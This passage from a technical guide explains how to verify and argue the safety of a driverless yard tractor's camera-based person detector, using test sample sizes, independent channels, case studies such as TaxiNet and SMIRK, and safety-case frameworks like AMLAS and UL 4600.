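A hundred tractors driving day and night would take 34 years to collect the encounters in the last row. Staged encounters are faster, but 300,000 of them at two minutes each would still take 10,000 hours.

One failure raises the requirement from 300,000 encounters to about 474,000. Even a tractor with a true failure rate of one in a million, ten times better than the target, would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300,000 encounters. The engineers should therefore decide before the test how many failures they will accept and how many encounters each number requires. If they keep testing until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

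### What makes an encounter count

The calculation also requires independent encounters. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a build or clothing that makes the detector miss them every time, and the engineers test it with 300 volunteers who each walk into the path 1,000 times. That makes 300,000 encounters, but the sample size for this kind of error is only 300. There is a 74% chance that none of the volunteers is someone the detector misses, so the tractor would probably pass even though its failure rate is 100 times the target.

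The test encounters must also resemble those in the yard. Burton points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) that a failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and that nobody can fully describe this distribution for a complex system. The rate measured in a test is therefore only a proxy for the rate in operation. For example, a system might fail with one crouching person in 100 and one standing person in a million. If one person in 10,000 crouches during the test, the overall failure rate is about two in a million, well within the target. If one in 500 crouches in the yard, the rate is 21 in a million, twice the target.

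Burton wants test inputs that represent operating conditions and can also expose failures. Doing both with one test set is hard, because a representative sample contains too few crouching people to reveal much about how the detector handles them. The engineers can run a separate test with many crouching people and then weight its result by how often people crouch in the yard. According to the National Academies, a separate team should collect the verification data so that the developers' blind spots do not carry over into the test. The team can also alter image backgrounds to check whether the detector relies on an accidental pattern.

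Finally, the system must stay the same throughout. If the developers retrain the detector after a miss, the earlier encounters no longer count towards the 300,000, because they were with a different detector.

### Evidence that two channels fail separately

With a laser scanner as a second channel, the depot can split its target of one missed person in 100,000 into two less demanding ones. The detector must miss no more than one person in 100, which takes 300 encounters to show, and the scanner no more than one in 1,000, which takes 3,000. That is 3,300 encounters in total, instead of 300,000. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the detector and scanner fail independently, and neither test can show that.

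What the engineers need is the scanner's failure rate in the encounters that the detector misses:

both fail = detector misses × share of those misses in which the scanner also fails

If the detector misses one person in 100, the scanner must fail in at most one in 1,000 of those misses for the whole chain to miss no more than one person in 100,000. Showing this takes 3,000 detector misses with no scanner failure. Random testing would need about 300,000 encounters to produce that many misses, as many as testing the whole chain directly.

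The engineers have to produce the conditions that make the camera fail, such as fog, low sun, or pallets that partly hide a person, and record both channels together. Switching the detector off and testing the scanner 3,000 times doesn't help, because that measures how the scanner performs in ordinary encounters. Producing the difficult conditions deliberately also lets the engineers collect 3,000 detector misses much faster, although they must weight each condition by how often it occurs in the yard. The test will still omit any cause of failure that nobody thought of.

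A smaller test may not reveal even a serious dependence. If 5% of the scanner's failures also affect the detector, as in the earlier design example, the scanner fails in about six of every 1,000 encounters that the detector misses. In 300 detector misses, the engineers would expect about two scanner failures but have a 17% chance of seeing none. In 3,000, they would expect about 18, so the dependence would be hard to overlook.

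### TaxiNet, from an error table to a wrong turn

If engineers know how often a network makes each kind of error, they can calculate how those errors affect the control loop. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* for an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

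The team first ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted its errors. This is the result for the aircraft's heading.

| True heading | Images | Classified as straight | Classified as left | Classified as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table for position shows that TaxiNet is right in 84% of images taken on the centre line but only 25% of those taken far to the left of it. Accuracy therefore falls as the aircraft drifts, when the aircraft most needs a correction. The team suggests that this is because most of the training took place on the centre line.

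Next, the researchers replaced the camera and network with these percentages. In their model, an aircraft that points straight ahead has a 67.5% chance of a correct heading estimate at each step, a 30.4% chance of "left" and a 2.1% chance of "right". The model also includes the controller's rules and a simplified description of the aircraft's motion. Together they form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. A program called PRISM then calculates the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turns more than 35 degrees away from it, within a given number of steps.

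The first two steps are short enough to follow by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. If TaxiNet wrongly classifies the heading as left, the controller usually steers right. Over all combinations of position and heading estimates, the aircraft turns right in 26.6% of cases and ends up right of the line, pointing right. From there it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again and exceeding the 35-degree limit, mainly because TaxiNet sometimes classifies a right heading as left. The chance of exceeding the limit this way is:

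0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01

That is one in 100 after only two steps. The paper's remark that TaxiNet makes no blatant errors, such as confusing the left of the centre line with the right, is nearly true of position, where it made eight such errors in 7,024 off-centre images. But the heading table contains 211 images in which the aircraft points right and TaxiNet gives "left". This error leads to the second wrong turn.

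The researchers then added a run-time guard. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to extract rules that link certain values inside the network to large errors. If an image matches one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. The system stops after ten rejections in a row. The last line of the table extends the calculation above.

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
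|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Position classified correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading classified correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Right heading classified as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Turn beyond 35 degrees within two steps | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Accuracy improves by only a few percentage points, but the chance of the dangerous turn falls by more than half. No score on a fixed dataset would have shown this, because the benefit comes from the model making one particular confusion less often.

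The model treats errors at successive steps as independent, which may make the guard look better than it is. If each image independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. But with low sun on the lens, all ten images could be rejected for the same reason. Wrong estimates could also persist from step to step, whereas in the model each step brings a new chance to correct them.

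The zero in the heading table is also uncertain. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but by the rule of three the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 700. The team calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out errors that had never occurred to keep the calculation manageable. Even so, the calculation could not go beyond four steps in two hours. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to produce estimates for 30 steps without intervals.

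### The same taxiway in daylight and darkness

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The team, which includes three of the earlier researchers, built a separate model for each group and calculated the aircraft's chance of straying too far from the centre line in 40 steps. These chances are worst cases for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

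| Light | Chance of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. In the pooled model, each step is bright or dark at random, so the aircraft usually has only a few dark steps before bright ones let it recover, but real darkness lasts longer. The yard tractor's engineers should likewise calculate the risk for a whole foggy shift separately instead of mixing foggy frames into an average day.

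The team also gives a rule for cases where nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. If the chance of an error is at most ε in every kind of stretch, and each stretch leaves the system in a state where this limit still holds, the chance of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With a limit of 1% per stretch, the bound reaches 63% after 100 stretches. The rule is therefore useful for long operation only if each stretch is very safe.

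### Proving part of the loop

A perception contract is a limit on a perception system's errors, strict enough for engineers to prove that the rest of the loop stays safe. The tractor's existing requirement of one detection while there is still time to stop could serve as this contract. If the brakes can stop the tractor within 7.5 metres, engineers can show by calculation that it stops in time after such a detection. The proof covers every speed and distance in the contract, so engineers don't need to test each one.

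They still have to check whether the detector meets the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have used contracts to prove that a car with camera-based lane keeping stays in its lane, but they checked whether the real perception system met the contract only on recorded data. The tractor therefore still needs the 300,000 encounters, although a test can now end with the detector's output, without involving the brakes.

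A safety guarantee that holds in one environment may fail in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use data from one environment to calculate a minimum probability of safe behaviour. They then use data from a new environment to estimate how likely it is that the model behind this guarantee still applies. In a simulated navigation task, this estimate was between 65% and 78% when the environment had not changed. It was zero in ten environments where they had biased the position estimates so strongly that the vehicle succeeded in only 3% to 51% of runs.

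The researchers left out milder changes, such as a slightly dirtier lens, because they could not be certain whether the original guarantee covered them. A depot would mostly face changes like these. The overall figure is also a median over all positions, so the model may fit much worse in half of them. The guarantee was also very cautious, since the guaranteed success rate was at least 58% of runs, while the unchanged system succeeded in all of them.

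Other methods consider every image the system might receive, without assigning probabilities. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how far each pixel can change when objects in the scene move, then uses this to calculate the range of states the system can reach.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply a similar idea to a simulated car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They replace the camera with a small generative model and divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they try either to prove that the car stops in time or to find a run in which it doesn't.

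| Camera model | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

A cell with a failure may also contain safe starting points, and no controller can stop a car in time if it starts too fast and too close. The proofs cover any sequence of images that the camera model can produce, including one in which the same error persists throughout, so they avoid a weakness of the TaxiNet model.

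However, the images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the proofs are harder for more accurate networks. For the colour version, the team could prove only 10 cells within 10 GPU-hours using the network with the smallest distance error, 0.17 metres, compared with 120 using a simpler network with an error of 0.38 metres. The proofs also apply only to the artificial camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and checked the colour version of that camera on images from a driving simulator. Its images may differ from the simulator's, and the simulator's may differ from those of a real road, but neither difference has been tested.

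### Sending bad messages on purpose

The engineers can use fault injection to find out how the rest of the chain responds when the detector fails. They corrupt the detector's messages while the tractor drives towards a dummy.

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Change "person" to "clear" in the first four frames | The tractor brakes on the fifth and stops in time |
| Cut off all messages | The tractor stops after the set waiting time |
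| Repeat an old "clear" message | The controller rejects its capture time and stops the tractor |
| Freeze the camera image while the detector keeps running | The capture time no longer advances, so the tractor stops |
| Send distances in feet in a new message format | The controller rejects the unknown format and stops the tractor |
| Crash the detector with a damaged image | The brakes come on, and the scanner keeps working |

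The first test also checks whether the tractor's brakes and processing are as fast as the integrator stated. By calculation, the detector has five frames in the shortest encounter, so the tractor should stop before the dummy even if the first four are wrong. If it touches the dummy after three wrong frames, the brakes or the processing are slower than stated. The engineers should repeat the test with the heaviest trailer and on wet ground.

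What a test reveals depends on where the engineers inject the fault, as Boeing showed when it tested the 737 MAX in a simulator without the faulty sensor. In the yard, changing a message to "clear" simulates a missed person but leaves the scanner unaffected. Spraying water at the front of the tractor may disturb both the camera and the scanner, which is the kind of common-cause failure the engineers need to find. Fault injection doesn't measure how often any of these faults occur, so it can supplement the count of encounters but not replace it.

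### When a simulated encounter counts

A simulator can run 300,000 encounters overnight, but the sample-size rule applies only to the simulated yard. If the simulator leaves out reflections from puddles, more runs will not show that those reflections confuse the detector. The National Academies say that differences between simulated and real data are one cause of poor performance after deployment. They also note that developers often have to simulate rare, dangerous situations because real examples are hard to collect.

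The depot can check its simulator by staging 300 encounters in the yard and recreating each one on the computer. The engineers should compare the encounters one by one, including the distance at which the detector first finds the person, because overall failure rates can match even when the detector fails in different encounters. If it misses three people in the yard and three different ones in the simulation, the simulator is producing failures for other reasons.

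Failures in simulation are useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because the engineers can stage the same encounter in the yard to see whether the system fails there too. Akinwande and colleagues found most of their failing runs by random sampling, the least demanding part of their procedure. Successes in simulation, however, count as evidence only for conditions in which the engineers have shown that the simulator and the yard agree.

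### Computing without acting

Before the chain controls the tractor, the depot can run it in shadow operation. An attendant drives while the detector and brake controller process live data, and the system records when it would have braked but doesn't apply the brakes. Ten tractors that each work 3,000 hours a year would encounter about 300 people. If the detector finds them all, and the encounters are independent and representative, a year of data supports the claim that it misses at most one person in 100.

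False alarms are easier to measure this way. At the permitted rate of one false stop in 100 operating hours, the same year would produce 300, enough to see whether they cluster in rain or at one corner of the yard.

The detector's log does not include the people it missed, so the engineers need another record of who was in the path. They can use the scanner, fixed cameras and the attendant's stops, but they will not count anyone missed by all three.

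In shadow operation, the chain's outputs also don't affect what the camera sees next, because the attendant is driving. The trial could therefore run for years without revealing that the tractor's own braking tilts the camera and hides people. People on foot may also behave differently when they can make eye contact with someone in the cab. The depot therefore needs a further stage in which the chain drives, at first at walking pace and with an attendant aboard. The engineers count encounters with people in this stage separately.

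### What fleet statistics can show

Operators of driverless taxis compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. This tests the whole chain in real traffic, which no dataset or simulator can do, but the result depends heavily on the comparison group. The human drivers should drive on similar roads at similar times of day, and both rates should include the same kinds of crash. Injury crashes give a fairer comparison than all collisions, because people often don't report minor bumps, while a driverless car's sensors record nearly all of them.

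Suppose a fleet had four injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20, which is 80% fewer. Even if the figure for human drivers is exact, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 49% to 95% fewer, because four crashes is a small number. The fleet would probably be safer than the human drivers, but how much safer would remain uncertain.

Deaths are even harder to compare. US traffic kills roughly one person per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Its software will almost certainly change several times over that distance, so the result would cover a mix of versions, some no longer on the road.

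A fleet's crash rate is a poor measure of any single component. Suppose a fleet of 100 yard tractors with detectors and scanners works 3,000 hours a year per tractor and meets 3,000 people a year in total. With the failure rates from the earlier design example, the fleet would hit somebody about once every five or six years. If a software update made the detector miss ten times as many people, the rate would rise to about once every two or three years, a change the depot could hardly tell from chance. But the detector's misses would rise from 30 a year to 300, and the scanner would catch nearly all of them. The engineers would notice the change within weeks if they counted how often the scanner stops a tractor for somebody the detector has missed.

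## Write the safety argument without the human

The safety argument has to show, in steps that a reviewer can check, how the test results support the conclusion that the tractor may drive with nobody aboard. Three of the five claims in the tractor's first argument depended on the attendant, so the engineers have to rebuild it.

### Claims, evidence and objections

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates at the consultancy Adelard for the UK's defence laboratory. Each argument combines a claim about the system, factual evidence such as a test report, and reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Nobody can test "the tractor is safe" directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one. A claim asserted without support is an assumption. Each claim also has a context in which it holds, such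 as the yard, the weather and the software version.

The steps between claims need support too. In the design with a scanner, the detector misses no more than one person in 100 and the scanner no more than one in 1,000. Together they miss no more than 6 in 100,000, but only if no more than 5% of the scanner's failures have a cause that also makes the detector fail. Bloomfield and colleagues call this condition a side claim, a statement that justifies the step.

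Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their outlines for brevity, but say a real case has to spell them out. Omissions like these hid much of the attendant's work, such as parking in fog.

The templates also formally include objections, called "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a video of the tractor driving at a crouching mechanic. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the fact that everyone in the test wore the same jacket. Engineers record each objection and answer it with further claims and evidence. There is no settled way to quantify the remaining doubts, so engineers usually have to judge whether an objection still matters.

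Each row of the attendant's inventory becomes an objection, such as "Attendants used to notice when the tractor passed close to people without slowing, and now nobody does." The safety argument is incomplete until it includes an answer to each one.

### The tractor's new argument

Suppose the depot builds the fence and fits the scanner. People then enter the tractor's path once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 100, and the two channels fail at the rates above. The table compares the old argument with the new one.

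| Claim | With an attendant | With an empty cab | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A person enters the path no more than once per 100 hours | No more than once per 1,000 hours | Needs a new count with the fence in place |
| Detection | The detector misses no more than one person in 10,000 | The detector and scanner together miss no more than 6 in 100,000 | Needs stronger evidence, covering both channels |
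| Braking | The controller stops the tractor in time after a report from the detector | The same, after a report from either channel | Needs extra tests with the scanner |
| Rescue | The attendant stops the tractor in nine of ten encounters that the detector misses | None | **Disappears** |
| Conditions | The attendant parks in fog and cleans the lens | A monitor recognises at least 99 of 100 foggy hours, and a washer cleans the lens | Needs entirely new evidence |
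| Correct use | None | The controller interprets every message as the detector's specification defines it | **New** |
| Containment | None | The scanner or a fixed rule stops the tractor before a wrong, late or missing message causes harm | **New** |
| Independence | Part of the rescue claim | No more than 5% of the scanner's failures have a cause that also makes the detector fail | **New** |
| Safe state | None | The tractor can reach a safe state from anywhere in the yard and hold it | **New** |

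The engineers then divide the tolerable rate of one collision in ten million hours among the possible causes.

| Cause of a collision | Calculation per hour | Collisions per ten million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels miss a person in tested conditions | 1/1,000 × 6/100,000 | 0.6 |
| The brakes fail when someone is in the path | 1/1,000 × 1/100,000 | 0.1 |
| The tractor runs in fog that the monitor overlooks | 1/1,000 × 1/100 foggy × 1/100 overlooked × 1/10 missed by both | 0.1 |
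| Causes that nobody has listed | Reserve | 0.2 |

The failure rates for brakes and fog are assumptions, like the others in this example. The reserve is a matter of judgement, but omitting it would mean assuming that the engineers had thought of everything.

To argue that the controller uses the detector's output correctly, its developers have to show that they and the detector's supplier mean the same thing by "path", "clear" and "metres", and that a single detection triggers the brakes. Most of the evidence comes from the message specification and from tests with deliberately corrupted messages. An attendant might have noticed a mistake in how the controller used the output from the way the tractor drove.

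The containment claim needs a time limit as well as a correct reaction. In the shortest encounter, the tractor must brake within half a second of the person appearing. If the detector stops sending messages just as the person appears, the controller can wait at most half a second for the next one. If it waits 0.3 seconds, the tractor stops with a metre to spare. Waiting one second might prevent some needless stops, but the tractor would hit the person unless the scanner intervened.

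**Independence.** The old rescue rate covered this because engineers measured it only in encounters that the detector missed. The new argument needs the same kind of evidence for the scanner. It must also allow for the fence, which may leave mostly crouching mechanics in the path. If the detector misses one in 10 of them instead of one in 100, the first line of the budget rises from 0.6 to more than 1.4, even if the scanner is unchanged, and the argument fails.

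The **safe state** claim still depends on a person, who has to check under the tractor after a collision. Other claims depend on people to lock the gates and refill the lens washer. People have minutes or hours to do these jobs, and someone else can check the work, so evidence about them is much easier to collect than evidence about a rescue within two seconds.

### What AMLAS supplies for the detector

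The detector's supplier can use AMLAS to build its part of the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues limit the method to the learned component and focus on models trained on labelled data before use. The argument for the whole tractor has to cover much that the method's six stages do not.

| Stage | What it supplies | What it leaves to the tractor's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the detector, based on the tractor's hazards, design and surroundings | Evidence that the hazard analysis and the permitted miss rate are right |
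| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on the model's performance and robustness | Requirements that the model cannot meet alone, such as response times that depend on hardware |
| 3. Data | Separate images for development, internal testing and verification, with checks on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | A correct description of the yard, without which nobody can judge relevance or completeness |
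| 4. Learning | The trained model, reasons for the main design choices and internal test results | The limits on cost and computing time that the model has to respect |
| 5. Verification | Tests or mathematical proofs, independent of the developers | Evidence that the test equipment resembles the real tractor |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests, a log of expected errors, and monitoring of inputs, outputs and assumptions | Evidence from operation that the detector still meets its requirements |

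The absence of a human matters most in Stages 1 and 6. The permitted miss rate carried into Stage 1 may still assume help from an attendant. In Stage 6, developers must show that the system responds acceptably when something goes wrong. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that measures the light and hands control back to a human driver when it gets too dark. With nobody aboard, the claim that the car responds acceptably would be false even if the light monitor worked perfectly.

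Another of their examples works without a driver. A pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate but falls short in some frames, so the car follows the majority result over several images. The traffic-sign experiment showed that such a vote can fail far more often than it would if the errors were independent, so there must be separate evidence that the vote is reliable before it can replace a human response.

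### Where other frameworks put the replacement

AMLAS has a companion for the whole system, *Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), also from the University of York. SACE has eight stages and covers systems that can make decisions without direct human control. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which builds on SACE, engineers derive the safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. Whatever replaces the attendant should therefore appear among those requirements. An engineer who starts this way has no human credit to subtract, which avoids one common mistake. But a fresh analysis may overlook unwritten habits, such as waiting for the shift change to clear, so it should start from the inventory.

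The Adelard templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. The monitor template includes guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, followed by recovery actions. In the yard, the fog monitor would be an environment guard, the lens check a health guard, and the speed limits a behaviour guard. The template provides for a side claim that the guards are sufficient in combination. The tractor's engineers could use it to identify which of the attendant's functions none of the guards cover. For example, none of the three guards would react if the system missed a person in good light.

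Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, for questions of autonomy that go beyond the learned component. Bloomfield and colleagues count it among the approaches that set high-level objectives and let developers decide how to meet them. A developer can choose a scanner, a fence or a lower speed, but has to argue that the choice is good enough. This suits new technology, but an assessor has to know what the human used to do, because an objective may look satisfied when nobody has mentioned a function that the human performed and the system doesn't.

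AMLAS alone would be the wrong choice for the tractor, because a supplier could complete all six stages correctly with a target that still includes the attendant. The depot needs one of the system-level approaches above AMLAS.

### SMIRK, a complete case with a driver in it

Borg and colleagues applied all six AMLAS stages to SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system. They published the software with the 34 documents, datasets and other items the method prescribes. SMIRK is driver assistance at the lowest level of automation, with a driver responsible for the car throughout. The team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

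When SMIRK's neural network finds a pedestrian in front of the car, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the camera image resembles the training data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests the object is new. In that case, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

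SMIRK runs this check only after the detector has found somebody, so the check can cancel a correct detection but cannot recover a missed one. The verification results in the table come from 158,066 simulated images with objects within 80 metres, unless the table gives another distance.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | None | 330 | 23 |
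| False detections per image | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians | None | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check cut false detections by a factor of 14 but increased missed pedestrians by the same factor. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres, where there is the least time to react. About 92% of them involved a single simulated figure, a male construction worker. The training images had shown only people in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder may have treated work clothes, which many people in a freight depot wear, as unfamiliar.

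SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that it has rejected once, whatever later images show, so one mistake can stop it from braking for a person at all. This design makes sense only while a driver can brake instead. An empty car should slow down for an unfamiliar object in its path.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row of the table doesn't fully support this. The requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of the five-image sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% is within only the 3% limit.

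The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25, and the team counted them all as passed, although two ended in collisions. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. SMIRK's task was to brake when a collision was imminent. The driver was responsible for choosing a speed at which the car could stop, but a driverless vehicle has to choose its own speed.

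The team admits several other limits. The simulator gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and the scenes contained little besides the road and one person or object. The system found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. The simulation also used only eight people, three of whom appeared in the verification images, so the 208,884 images in total provide much less variety than their number suggests.

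Several of SMIRK's claims would fail if the car had no driver.

| Claim in SMIRK's case | What the driver contributes | In a driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A missed pedestrian is easy to control | Brakes when SMIRK does not | False |
| It is acceptable not to brake when the image looks unfamiliar | Keeps control of the car | False, because the car drives on towards a possible person |
| The detector may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Can avoid some of the resulting collisions | Unsupported until engineers derive a new limit |
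| The car stays within its operating conditions | Can notice dusk or fog | Unsupported, because the autoencoder examines only the area around a detected object |
| Braking when a collision is imminent is enough | Chooses a suitable speed beforehand | Unsupported without a rule for choosing the speed |

The fourth row results from a design decision. The team first gave the autoencoder whole images, which looked promising for recognising nightfall or heavy fog. But the background hid the difference between a pedestrian and a cone, so the team restricted the check to the area around the object. A driverless version would need to check both the whole image and the area around the object.

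The evidence on how the team generated its data and kept verification independent does not depend on the driver, so it could stay in the safety case, although it would still describe a simulator.

### Explanations that nobody reads

Developers of learned components often produce explanations for operators. Hawkins and colleagues describe an eye-disease system that maps the retina before giving a diagnosis, so that clinicians can understand the reason for the diagnosis. They suggest testing the maps by showing them to clinicians without the diagnosis. The map can be a safeguard because a clinician who finds it odd can reject the diagnosis.

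If another machine acts on the diagnosis, nobody looks at the map in time to prevent an error. Hawkins and colleagues accept interpretability as a safety requirement only if developers link it clearly to a safety outcome. Without a human in the chain, that link is missing, so the safety argument should not count the explanation as a way of stopping errors. A brake controller can use only information that its rules can process, such as a confidence value or "cannot tell".

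Explanations are still useful before and after operation. An engineer can use them to look for accidental patterns, such as a detector that responds to a yellow trailer instead of the person next to it, and an investigator can use them after a collision. Borg and colleagues had readers like the investigator in mind, since they define interpretability in terms of somebody who assesses the safety argument. SMIRK's models do not explain their outputs. The team instead chose a simple measure of success, a 50% overlap between the pedestrian's predicted and true positions in the image.

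Even this measure misled people, because it counted a detection as false when the detector found a distant child but drew the box too small, although braking would have been right. Explanations of individual images are also weak evidence. Highlighting a person's outline helps explain one correct result, but it doesn't show how often the detector will miss people.

### Who answers for the decision

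Society has often relied on a qualified person, such as a driver or a doctor, to interpret vague safety criteria in each case and take responsibility for the decision. Hawkins and colleagues point out that once a learned component takes over such decisions, developers and experts have to interpret these criteria during design. In the yard, an attendant used to judge how closely the tractor could pass somebody, but now an engineer has to specify a distance months in advance, perhaps one metre at walking pace.

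The safety case should therefore name a person or organisation to answer for every claim, because nobody will correct a claim that has no owner. The supplier can answer for the detector's miss rate in the agreed conditions. The integrator can answer for correct use, braking, containment and the independence of the two channels. The depot controls the fence, the operating hours and the inspections after a collision. Courts may divide legal liability differently.

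Liability was a concern in the SMIRK project even though nobody could get hurt. Borg and colleagues found that companies were very reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions can halt a research project. The researchers largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what and added a disclaimer that users assume all responsibility and risk. The disclaimer may be reasonable for a simulator, but in a yard it would assign the risk to people who can't influence what the tractor does.

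A remote supervisor can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an alarm that had been on the screen for ten minutes, but not for a sudden collision, because they are too slow to prevent it.

### Compare with the attendant or set a fixed limit

Someone also has to decide how safe the empty tractor must be. According to Hawkins and colleagues, developers can take the criterion from an existing system, from standards, or from people who know the setting well. The obvious comparison for the tractor is the version that had an attendant. The result depends on how good the attendant was. The table shows this for a detector that misses one person in 10,000, assuming one encounter per 100 hours.

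| Share of missed people the attendant rescues | Collisions per ten million hours with the attendant | Effect of "no worse than before" |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | Allows five times the tolerable rate |
| 9 in 10 | 1 | Same as the fixed limit |
| 99 in 100 | 0.1 | Ten times stricter than the fixed limit |

The argument for the comparison is that people in the yard should not become less safe because the depot wants to save wages. If the attendant is excellent, a fixed limit alone would allow that. A comparison may also be the only option when no accepted limit exists. But if the attendant is poor, it lets the depot keep the same failings. Collisions are also far too rare for the depot to compare the two versions directly, so the comparison depends on a rescue rate that is hard to measure.

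The fixed limit is therefore the better basis for the tractor's safety argument, and the comparison is a useful second test if the evidence about the attendant is good. Risk should also be as low as reasonably practicable, so the depot should consider whether it could do more at a sensible cost. At the budgeted 0.8 collisions per ten million hours, 100 tractors each working 3,000 hours a year would hit somebody about once in 42 years. A measure that halved this rate would prevent one collision in about 83 years. That could justify brighter lamps but perhaps not a second scanner on every tractor. This principle cannot replace the fixed limit, because the best detector that anyone can reasonably build may still be too dangerous to use.

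### A reviewer's list of recurring faults

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) collects earlier criticisms of safety cases. Critics found too little guidance on building effective arguments, a tendency towards confirmation bias, and poor ways of expressing uncertainty. A reviewer of a chain without human control can look for these faults in particular:

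- **A hidden human.** Search for phrases such as "alerts the operator" or "returns control", and ask what happens if nobody responds.
- **An inherited target.** Trace each error limit back to the tolerable accident rate. A limit from an earlier project or a manned version may include help that no longer exists.
- **Multiplication without a side claim.** Wherever the argument multiplies two failure rates, ask for evidence from cases in which one safeguard had already failed.
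- **A limit that moves.** Compare the number in the requirement with the one in the test report, as in SMIRK's five-image sequences.
- **A test of the wrong outcome.** Check whether "passed" means that the brakes came on or that nobody got hurt.
- **A safeguard that shifts the risk.** Ask for missed and false detections before and after each added check, and separately for the people whom the machine will meet most often.
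- **Many samples from few sources.** Count the different people, places and days behind the images.
- **A safe state without a route.** Ask how the machine gets there with the fault present, and who comes to release it.
- **Objections from friends only.** Have somebody outside the project write the opposite case, that the machine is unsafe, and see which of its points the argument has already answered.

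## Keep the argument true in operation

The tractor's attendant used to radio the depot when the tractor stopped late. Nobody makes that call now that the cab is empty, and a serious fault may have no visible effect. Suppose one tractor's detector gets stuck on "clear". With the fence in place, a person enters the path once in 1,000 hours, so a tractor that works 3,000 hours a year would run for four months on average before the detector missed anyone. Nearly every message in those months would be correct. But only the scanner would be protecting people, and the tractor would hit somebody about once in a million hours, ten times the tolerable rate.

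Even when people see a machine go wrong, they may not report it. In autumn 2025, driverless Waymo taxis repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped to let children on or off. Bus drivers didn't report this to the school district's police, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The police found the violations only after a similar incident in Atlanta led them to review video from the buses' cameras. The depot can't count on complaints either, so it has to look for evidence that its safety argument is failing.

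### Give each claim its own indicator

A safety indicator is a measurement from operation that changes when a particular claim in the safety argument stops being true. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, calls it a safety performance indicator. Collisions are too rare to work as indicators, as the fleet statistics showed. Useful indicators count events that happen more often and that contradict a claim even when nobody gets hurt.

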